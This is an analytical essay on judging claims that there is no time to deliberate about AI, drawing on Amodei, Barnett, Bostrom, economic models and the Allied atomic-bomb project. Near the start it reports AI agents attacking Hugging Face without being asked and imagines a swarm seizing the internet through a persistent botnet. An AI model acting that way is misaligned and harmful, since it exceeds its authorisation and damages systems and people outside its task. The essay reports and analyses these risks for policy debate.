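# When Claims That There Is No Time to Deliberate About AI Are Warranted

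## What a closing-window claim says and what it must show

A closing-window claim is a claim that people will lose an option by some date and so must act before they have finished deliberating. Politicians, company heads and campaigners make such claims about artificial intelligence to argue for building it faster, for slowing or pausing it, or for giving governments emergency powers over it. Some windows do close, but a closing-window claim, if true, is also a reason to cut short the checking that would show whether it is true.

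Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a claim of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). That summer, a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that AI companies should therefore make their models more capable at a slower pace and spend the time gained on safety.

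### The four parts of the claim

Anyone who argues this way asserts four things, and each can be false while the others are true:

- An event is coming by some date.
- After the event, an option that people have today is gone.
- The proposed act would preserve that option.
- Deliberation would take longer than the time left.

In Amodei's case, the event is a capability, and the dates run from about March to September 2027. He forecasts what a swarm could do by then, which is easier to defend than a forecast of what one will do. The essay gives less detail about the option that would be lost. Presumably the option is to put safeguards in place before there are systems that need them, but engineers might be able to clean up even a huge botnet at great expense. If so, the world would suffer a disaster but keep the option. The claim that the option would be lost therefore depends heavily on the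 word "persistent".

In a separate essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that time is short and compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. The American calendar gives the comparison some support. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled, and that Democrats would take over both houses of Congress in January 2027. A bill introduced on the first day of the new Congress would have two to eight months to pass before Amodei's dates, and the White House might be unenthusiastic about it.

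A claimant can be right about the coming event and still propose the wrong remedy. Suppose the forecast is right and Anthropic alone slows down. Its competitors carry on, and one of them produces the dangerous swarm on schedule. Anthropic had already conceded this point in a passage quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and security. The company wrote that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up.

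Amodei's plan goes further than a pause by one company. Anthropic immediately commits to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The slowdown itself depends on agreements among companies in democratic countries, some of which would be legal only with government help, and eventually on agreement with authoritarian governments. People who agree with Amodei about the botnet could still disagree with him about the remedy. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on the essay, was not convinced that the measures address the risk described. Others share the fear and want something stronger. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts warned that legislation Amodei later proposed would still permit dangerous progress, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders were pushing a bill to ban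 superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards exist.

A remedy meant to gain time must also gain time that someone can use. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models available then. He believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn from how current models misbehave.

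### Three windows

Claims about AI concern at least three different windows, and evidence that one of them is closing may have no bearing on the others.

In the first, a rival is first to develop a more capable kind of AI, usually either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly all the mental work that people can do, or superintelligence, which goes far beyond that. The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the mathematician Irving John Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones again. This is now called recursive self-improvement,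 and it explains why some people in the field expect a small lead to become permanent. The rival is nearly always China. Vice President Vance, for example, warned that an America that paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Arbel and Tokson (2026), who quote the remark in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, reply that the competition has no finish line. If they are right, a rival may well pull ahead, but others could still catch up.

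The second window closes when a capability arrives before the safeguards for it. Amodei's botnet is one example, and Barnett (2026) gives another in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett asks whether governments that one day want to restrain AI will still be able to. The answer depends largely on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and inspectors can find a site that large. The finished model runs on only a few chips. If its developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run it, and it is then called an open-weight model. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and once thousands of people have copies of a dangerous model, no authority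 can recall it.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities rather than by a fixed threshold of size or computing power, so a rule written for frontier models will cover different systems from one year to the next.

Political windows can close too. A change of control in Congress opens one, and at least its opening date is public. Barnett describes slower changes that work against restraint. It becomes harder as armies, businesses and households come to depend on AI, and AI companies can lobby harder against it as they grow richer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses windows that close early, including the "veil of ignorance", when nobody yet knows who will come out on top and so everybody has some reason to accept fair rules. The doubtful part of a claim about a political window is usually whether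 missing it would cause a lasting loss. Legislatures change hands again, and Barnett classes the influence of AI companies as reversible, though he considers dependence on AI difficult to reverse.

People who want AI developed faster mostly warn that a rival might get ahead, while those who want it developed more slowly mostly point to missing safeguards. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) makes the second kind of claim in its title. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) makes both kinds. It calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and calls for slowing down in the same paragraph. These positions are compatible only if the slowdown is small enough, or shared widely enough, to keep the lead over those states.

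### Four questions to put to a claim

A deadline can push people to act whether or not it is real. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) draws on the ancient Greek distinction between *chronos*, time as dates and durations, and *kairos*, the right moment to act. Urgent writing turns *chronos* into *kairos* by presenting a date as a reason to act now. The four questions below separate the two.

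**Can anyone verify the threat?** This question applies to both the event and its date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The figure of 6 to 12 months is only an extrapolation from the speed of recent progress, and the companies hold the best evidence about that speed. METR has examined some of this evidence. Salvaggio reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they would earlier have improved in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to help from AI. Anthropic had commissioned the report, and it redacted the evidence METR found most useful on the ground that it might help competitors. METR's judgement is worth more than the company's own, but the public cannot check how METR reached it.

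Full verification of a closing-window claim may be too much to ask. Barnett argues that there are no clear "points of no return", and that governments may recognise a threshold only after passing it. Published estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability range from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 60. At the low figure, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years. At the high figure, it would take about three. Nobody can predict when a window will close from estimates this far apart. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, and he proposes fairly modest measures: tracking chips, research on monitoring them, reporting by developers, and talks with China. The same uncertainty would be a much weaker argument for drastic measures.

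**What does the claimant stand to gain?** In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes this kind of slowdown attractive to the leading company.

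A stake like this makes a speaker's warning weaker evidence. Suppose a company head would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning should then multiply a listener's odds that the danger is real by nine. If the warning is good for business, and the same person would issue it 60% of the time even without any danger, it should multiply the odds by only 1.5. This discount applies only to the speaker's word. Anthropic's having shares to sell doesn't change the reliability of the records of what the agents did at Hugging Face, and a listener who dismisses those records because of who cites them is also making a mistake.

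**Can the losses from waiting be reversed?** If people can later recover what they lose by postponing a decision, they usually have time to deliberate, even when the loss is large. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose control of AI development and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The first group includes the release of a dangerous model and continued progress in training methods. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they show that "the window is closing" can describe situations that differ greatly in how reversible they are. The World Internet Conference similarly advises monitoring and adjusting where harm builds up slowly, and testing before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

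**Who is harmed if the claim is wrong?** A false alarm is an urgency claim that people press or act on when the window is not closing. A missed alarm is a closing window that people deny or notice too late. The two errors often harm different people. If AI companies slow down for a danger that does not exist, some of those harmed are patients waiting for treatments that AI would have helped to find. Amodei knows this harm well, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the companies do not slow down and the botnet comes, everyone who uses the internet is harmed, including people who never had a say. Claimants who would suffer little from their own error have less reason to be careful, and the people who would suffer from it deserve a hearing before the decision, however short the time.

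### "No moment for deliberation"

Lawyers tried to write a strict test for such claims long before AI. In 1837 rebels against British rule in Upper Canada, now part of Ontario, held Navy Island in the Niagara River. The United States was neutral, but American sympathisers were sending the rebels men and supplies on a steamboat, the *Caroline*. On the night of December 29 a force from Canada crossed into American territory, drove off the crew and set the boat on fire. The American minister in London formally demanded redress in May 1838, as *The case of Alexander McLeod* recounts, and Britain pleaded self-defence.

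The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, answered that plea in a note of April 24, 1841. He wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". His words became a standard formula in international law for when a state may strike first, and the Nuremberg tribunal reaffirmed it after the Second World War. It is doubtful that the raid itself met this standard. *The Merits of the Case* cites a historian who concluded that it "hardly met the requirements", and the English lawyer Robert Phillimore, who defended it in 1842 by pointing out that the rebels' guns fired on the British frontier day and night.

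Webster put the burden of proof on whoever had skipped the deliberation, and that rule suits AI. So does "no choice of means", which requires a claimant to explain why a milder step would not have worked. The requirement that the threat be instant is harder to apply. Six months leaves time to deliberate, so Amodei's claim would fail, as would any other claim that gives a date. The requirement is reasonable for an armed attack, which people can usually see coming. But if Barnett is right that the decisive thresholds in AI are invisible until they are crossed, a government that waited for an instant and overwhelming necessity would always be too late.

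### Three safeguards

Legislators can act fast and still leave some room for deliberation, without waiting for certainty or taking the claimant's word. One way is a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless they renew it. They can then debate the case properly after the emergency vote, with better evidence.

In an independent review, the claim is examined by people who can see the evidence and do not gain if the claim is believed. Such people are hard to find in AI, because those who can see the evidence tend to work for the companies or with them. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have access to the evidence, but their independence would depend on who chooses them, who pays them and what they may publish.

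A pre-agreed trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated action. It lets people deliberate early, before anyone knows whom the trigger will hurt. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes a proposal for the industry to agree on how to pause before it needs to, with recursive self-improvement as the trigger. The weakness is that people can disagree about whether they have observed the condition. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its systems. On a loose reading, AI was therefore already speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter reading, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says "we are not there yet". Unless the parties agree beforehand which measurement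 counts, they will have the same argument about urgency when the trigger is supposed to take effect.

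## How to weigh the cost of waiting against the cost of a rushed mistake

The answers to the four questions about a closing-window claim can support different conclusions. For instance, a threat may be uncertain but terrible, while the proposed remedy would harm people who never asked for it. A short calculation shows how the answers combine.

Suppose that people can either act now or deliberate first. Five quantities bear on the choice:

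- p is the chance that the window closes while they deliberate.
- L is the loss if it closes and the action would have been right.
- q is the chance that the action is a mistake.
- H is the harm that the mistake would do.
- r is the share of mistakes that deliberation would catch.

If they act now, they suffer H whenever the action is a mistake, so their expected loss is q·H. If they deliberate first, they can lose in two ways. The action may be right and the window may close, which costs (1 − q)·p·L on average. Or the action may be a mistake that deliberation fails to catch, which costs q·(1 − r)·H. Subtracting one total from the other leaves a simple rule. Waiting is better when

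q·r·H > (1 − q)·p·L

The left side is the harm that deliberation prevents, and the right side is the loss from missing the window. For example, if an action has a 30% chance of being a mistake, deliberation would catch half of all mistakes, and H and L both equal 100, the left side is 15 and the right side is 70p. People should then wait unless p is above about 21%.

That bar moves a long way when one of the losses is mostly reversible:

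| Harm of a mistake (H) | Loss if the window closes (L) | Act now only if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 21% |
| 10 | 100 | 2% |
| 100 | 10 | never: wait even if the window is sure to close |
| 10 | 10 | 21%, but less depends on the choice |

A 10% chance of losing the opportunity to act justifies a hasty measure if people can mostly undo it, but not if they are stuck with it.

People who say there is no time to deliberate usually argue about p, but q, the chance that the action is a mistake, matters just as much. If q falls from 30% to 10%, the bar drops from 21% to under 6%. If q rises to 50%, the bar rises to 50% too. Someone who wants fast action can therefore make the case by showing that the remedy works, without new evidence about the deadline.

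The rule is simplified in two ways. It ignores the chance that deliberation will lead people to reject a right action. If that would happen 10% of the time, the bar falls from 21% to about 13%. The rule also ignores the fact that people who miss the chance to act can't make a mistake by acting, and allowing for this raises the bar to about 27%.

How long people deliberate also matters, because p grows with time. Suppose a window has a 50% chance of closing within a year, at a steady rate. A year of deliberation is then too risky on the figures above. But the chance that the window closes within a month is only about 6%, and if a month's review would catch even a quarter of mistakes, it is worth the risk as long as p is below about 11%, so people should take the month. Even when there is no time for the usual procedure, there is often time for a shorter one.

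### Why an honest claimant can call for haste too early

Now suppose the person raising the alarm would bear only a tenth of H but all of L. A company head could be in this position if a rushed product would mostly harm the public while a missed opportunity would ruin the company. For that person H is 10, so the bar is about 2%, while for society it is still 21%. If everyone agrees that the window has a 10% chance of closing, the company head will sincerely call for haste even though society should wait. Checking the company head's facts would not reveal the problem, because nobody has lied.

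*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) reached a similar result about when to launch a superintelligent system. Binder found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. He also drew the worrying conclusion that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer.

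The bias can also favor waiting. If the public would blame an official for a mistake but hardly at all for a missed opportunity, the official bears all of H and perhaps a tenth of L. The official would then rather wait even if the window were certain to close.

### Option value

Waiting has value because people may learn something in the meantime. Economists call this option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that people who compare only the average costs and benefits of an irreversible project will go ahead too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

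A planner is deciding whether to build a dam that would flood a valley. The dam is equally likely to prove worth 60 more than the valley or 40 less. Building it now gains 10 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages would build it. But if a study will settle the matter by next year, the planner can wait and build only in the good case, which gains 30 on average (half of 60). Because the flooding can't be undone, keeping the choice open is worth the difference of 20, minus any benefits lost during a year without the dam.

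Companies face the same problem when they invest. According to the research summarised in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a firm facing an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff should usually demand more than a positive expected return before it commits. This applies only if the firm can still make the decision later and its losses in the meantime have a limit. In the rule above, option value enters through r. A pause in which nobody studies anything has an r of zero, so it isn't worth even a small risk of missing the window.

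The dam is an easy case because only one of the two choices is final, but often both are. In climate policy, a government that closes power plants early cannot get back the money that built them, and one that keeps them open cannot easily remove the carbon dioxide they emit. With AI, Barnett points out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, which is a reason to wait. But waiting also means that some patients could die before a cure arrives. Irreversibility doesn't help people choose in such cases, so they have to compare the sizes of the losses and ask what they expect to learn by waiting, and whether they will learn it in time to act.

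Decision-makers can also look for actions that keep both options open, such as Barnett's proposal to track AI chips. Tracking would preserve a government's ability to restrain AI later, and the government could stop tracking if the danger turned out to be small.

### Learning by waiting

So far r has been a number picked for the example. The advice of economists who model dangerous technologies depends heavily on where the learning comes from.

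Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that information about the risk comes from the passage of time. In their model, an economy can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, sectors that have adopted it suffer damage in proportion to its power, and some of them can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Suppose society initially puts the probability that a disaster is coming at 30%, and that such a disaster would take ten years on average to arrive. After ten years without one, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to about 14%.

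A planner who cares about the whole economy moves a sector to the new technology when

α·N − O > μ·λ·η·[O/(ρ − g) + (δ − α)·N/(ρ − G)]

O and N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, g and G are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's output plus the damage δ in excess of the benefit α, in every future year. The planner discounts the future at the rate ρ.

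Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting in sectors where misuse would do little damage. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up only once a disaster looks unlikely. Private firms adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, because the sectors that are most dangerous for society aren't always the most dangerous for the firms in them. Separate taxes for each sector would correct both problems. If governments can't manage that, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

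Their most surprising result is that faster growth in a new technology may justify faster adoption at first, but after some date it means that fewer sectors should have adopted it. The reason is in the last term of the formula. With a discount rate of 5%, raising the technology's growth from 3% to 4% doubles the weight on future damage, since ρ − G falls from 2% to 1%. The future benefits grow too, but a short delay forfeits only a small part of them, while a disaster that locks in the damage causes a much larger loss.

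This is a good reply to anyone who says that AI is improving too fast for caution, but a weaker reply to a closing-window claim, because no window closes in the model. There is no rival, and a society that waits can always adopt a better version of the technology later. In terms of the rule, Acemoglu and Lensman set p to zero. They also assume that if disaster strikes, the damages outweigh the technology's benefits, and they ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

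### Learning by doing

In the model, people learn about the danger equally fast whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can often recognise misuse without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, also studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, but assumes that people learn by using the technology.

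The advice can reverse if harms come to light only in use. A society that holds back entirely then learns nothing, so r is close to zero and there is little reason to wait. Some early adoption becomes a way to find out about harms, and a better one the more easily people can withdraw the technology afterwards. Caution may also have side effects. Gans cites research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

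Both kinds of learning probably occur with AI. Researchers can learn a lot about a model's behaviour in a laboratory, and better methods for studying it may develop with time alone. The model's effects on schools or elections are hard to see before millions of people use it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both costs together. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. Scaling up and waiting both reveal information, but scaling up risks spreading something dangerous, while waiting delays the gains. The firm knows at least as much as its regulator and is more willing to gamble than society is, either because it suffers less from a bad outcome or because it gains more from a good one.

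The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly how keen it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given its own information, and makes that level the cap. As evidence comes in, the cap can rise faster or slower. For example, a regulator might let a company offer a new system to 1% of its customers, and raise the limit to 10% after three months without a serious accident.

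The idea behind the proof is fairly simple. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can do no better than control the technology itself, and the cap achieves the same result. If the firm knows more and goes slower than the cap allows, then even a firm inclined to take risks has seen a reason to hold back, and its slower pace leaves society no worse off.

In a second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. This matters because people who claim urgency often ask to set aside an earlier rule. But the theorem covers only one firm and one regulator. A government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to raise the cap that the model omits, so the theorem does not show that such a government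 would keep to the limit.

### Small trials

People usually have options between acting fully and doing nothing. In the usual model of investment, a company considering an AI system can install it now or wait to see how the technology develops. Tewari, a venture investor, adds a third choice, a small pilot that earns nothing directly but teaches the company how to use such a system.

Suppose a company's yearly surplus from an AI system equals its skill multiplied by the quality of the AI, and both are 10 today. Installing the system costs 180. Next year, the quality of available AI is equally likely to stay at 10 or rise to 40, but a system installed today would capture only a tenth of the improvement. Ignoring interest, installing now is worth 35 over the two years. Waiting is worth 110, because the company can install the better version if it arrives and otherwise do nothing. If the company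 also runs a pilot while it waits, at a cost of 20, and this raises its skill from 10 to 12, waiting is worth 130 after paying for the pilot.

In general, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Greater uncertainty about future AI raises the value of both piloting and waiting, but not the value of installing now. Faster progress can make a company more eager to experiment but less willing to commit, as long as a system installed today would miss most of the later improvements. If the system is easy to upgrade, or the immediate profits are large, the company may do better to install now.

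The same reasoning applies to society, with some care. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that people run a trial while they deliberate. The trial exposes a twentieth of the population to the possible mistake, an average loss of 1.5. It also raises the share of mistakes caught from 50% to 80%, a gain of 9. The threshold for acting at once therefore rises from 21% to about 32%, so the trial strengthens the case against rushing, even though running it is a kind of action.

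A trial works only if the harm it causes stays small. A hospital can stop using a faulty diagnostic program after a month, but a company that publishes an open-weight model as a trial can't undo the release, even if few people download it on the first day.

### Bostrom's argument that delay costs lives

In all these models, society loses some output or profit by waiting. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about human extinction, thinks the main loss is lives. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and even reverse ageing, but with each year of delay it would arrive too late for tens of millions more people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

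He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x)·1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

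The 97% figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk that would still leave people better off would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. Bostrom has since explained that 97% is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, in a model that leaves out much else, and not a level of risk he considers acceptable.

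The more useful part of the paper asks how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. Each year of waiting costs a living person roughly a 2.5% chance of dying first. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the first year lowers the risk by five percentage points, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. If the risk is 5%, the same rate of progress gains only half a point, and it is better to launch. The best waiting time in years is

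(1/s)·ln[D·(m + s)/(m − n)]

where D is the risk today, s is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. Some of Bostrom's results are:

| Share of risk removed per year | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
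| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety research favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast research does so because it soon finishes the job.

Bostrom then adds complications and finds that the general pattern holds up, which is true when research is fast. With a 50% risk today and research that halves it every year, the best wait is 3.9 years. It stays at 3.9 years if people discount the future at 3% a year, falls to 3.2 if life after the launch is also twice as good, and is 3.6 if extra years are worth less to people who already have many. When research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best wait is zero in the basic version, 29 years with discounting,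 zero if life after the launch is also twice as good, and 4.4 years if extra years are worth less to people who already have many. So the best wait depends on the rate of safety progress, which nobody knows, and, when progress is slow, on philosophical choices about how to value future years.

In the most detailed version, Bostrom assumes that researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so a pause is most valuable after developers build AGI and before they deploy it widely. His slogan for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a 20% risk today, the best pause ranges from nothing to 1.3 years across eight scenarios. If safety tests are available, launching when the results are good enough is better than fixing the length of the pause in advance. In one scenario testing brings the average launch forward by about two years, and in another it delays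 the launch by more than a year and lowers the risk.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. It considers only people who are alive now. The best launch date also varies between people, and is earlier for those who are old, sick or poor than for those who are young and comfortable. Nor can anyone simply choose a date. A pause might come too early and use up the public's willingness to pause again, push the work towards less careful developers, or never end. He is relatively favourable to a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

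Bostrom's window is real for an 85-year-old, and life tables show roughly when it will close. That is better evidence than most claims about closing windows have. The weak points in his argument are the remedy, which depends on superintelligence delivering radical life extension to nearly everyone, and the size of the risk.

### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Most critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that it counts only existing people. Bostrom's own earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In 2003 he argued that if those people count, even very long delays can be justified when they lower the risk of extinction. In a discussion of the paper's online version, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a small chance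 of immortality, and if they had, humanity would probably be extinct.

Bostrom replied that he does not think this perspective is correct all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more complicated view. He thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. He also doubted that governments care much about distant generations, since they spend far more on current voters. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. That seems right, and it greatly affects the result, because if extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, the rule's H is larger than Bostrom's calculation allows.

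One participant in the discussion tested what would happen if people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. So in this case the model gives only a mild selfish reason to hurry, which a modest concern for posterity outweighs.

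Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things existing people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children does favour waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours haste, and the two may roughly cancel. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis of extinction that he had put off. It is reasonable in philosophy to study one consideration at a time, but people alive now have this wish, so even a study confined to them is incomplete without it.

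Others asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom does consider the case where ordinary medicine sharply reduces ageing. He calculates that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with a lower risk of death than waiting 10 years carries today. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and the main tables assume that it doesn't happen. In reply, he agreed that better medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that progress against ageing has been slow so far.

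The models also leave out outcomes worse than death, because the worst that can happen in them is that everybody dies. One participant feared, for example, that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but a few companies could launch superintelligence without asking anybody. Häggström would require the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would think the question absurd if someone offered them a thousand years of life at even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030. He also fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally, whatever limits Bostrom attaches to them.

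Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that one can work out how a choice would affect people's interests without deciding who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but Bostrom's own results make consent more important. They imply that an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old should want different launch dates, yet both will face the same risk on the same day, whichever date the developers choose.

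## The fear of a German atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

The Allied project to build an atomic bomb began with the claim that Germany might build one first, and that if the Allies waited until they were sure, they would be too late to build their own. The claim was reasonable when physicists first made it. By the end of 1944 American leaders knew that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war, but the project went on for other reasons.

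### What the first warnings rested on

In the winter of 1938–39 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin, helped by the exiled physicist Lise Meitner, discovered that uranium nuclei can split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. Physicists everywhere could read about this, and some of the best were in Germany.

On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein signed a warning to President Roosevelt, *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, which the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had helped write. Einstein thought a chain reaction was almost certain in the near future, but called powerful bombs "conceivable – though much less certain". His only evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that a senior German official's son worked at a Berlin institute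 that was repeating American experiments. Both facts were consistent with a bomb project, but also with ordinary research into a new source of energy. Einstein asked only for a contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of uranium ore, and money for experiments. Most of this would have been useful even if Germany had no bomb project.

Seven months later, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, made a much stronger case. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would make a bomb that could destroy the centre of a big city. They knew of nobody else who had thought of this, and said it was quite possible that nobody in Germany had. But they argued that no shelter would protect a population against such a bomb, so the best defence was to threaten to retaliate with another.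 Because separating the uranium would take at least several months, a country that began only when it knew Germany had the bomb would begin too late.

Frisch and Peierls calculated that a bomb would need about 600 grams of uranium, far below the modern figure of about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. The mistake made a German bomb look easier to build and hide. They thought a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice, but the plants the Americans eventually built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used almost 1% of the country's electricity. Frisch and Peierls did say that their figure was uncertain, and they proposed separating a small amount of uranium at once to settle it.

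### Why the Allies could not easily check

Frisch and Peierls suggested watching for unusual activity at uranium mines and German purchases of uranium abroad, and finding out where Klaus Clusius, who had invented the best separation method, was working. They also wanted their own memorandum kept secret, because a rumour might give a German scientist the idea. Secrecy was sensible, but if both sides hid their work, each would have to guess what the other was doing.

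German physicists kept publishing during the war. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, count some 500 wartime papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals. Many were by people a bomb project could hardly have spared. Peierls followed these journals in the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, read a German paper on uranium that suggested the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deliberate deception.

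Oppenheimer was right to be careful, but this kind of caution can make a claim impossible to refute. If signs of a German project are alarming and a lack of signs may be a trick, the question can't be settled by reading, only by sending someone to look.

### What Germany did

The German army's weapons office took charge of uranium research when war broke out in September 1939. In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results during the war, and the army handed the uranium work back to a civilian council. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, told a military delegation that he was sceptical about a bomb. Germany then gave up the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*.

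Albert Speer, the armaments minister, turned instead to the V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks. The uranium research continued, but cost only about 10 million marks over the whole war. The United States formally set up the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the bomb, in August 1942, about two months after Germany had decided against an industrial effort of its own.

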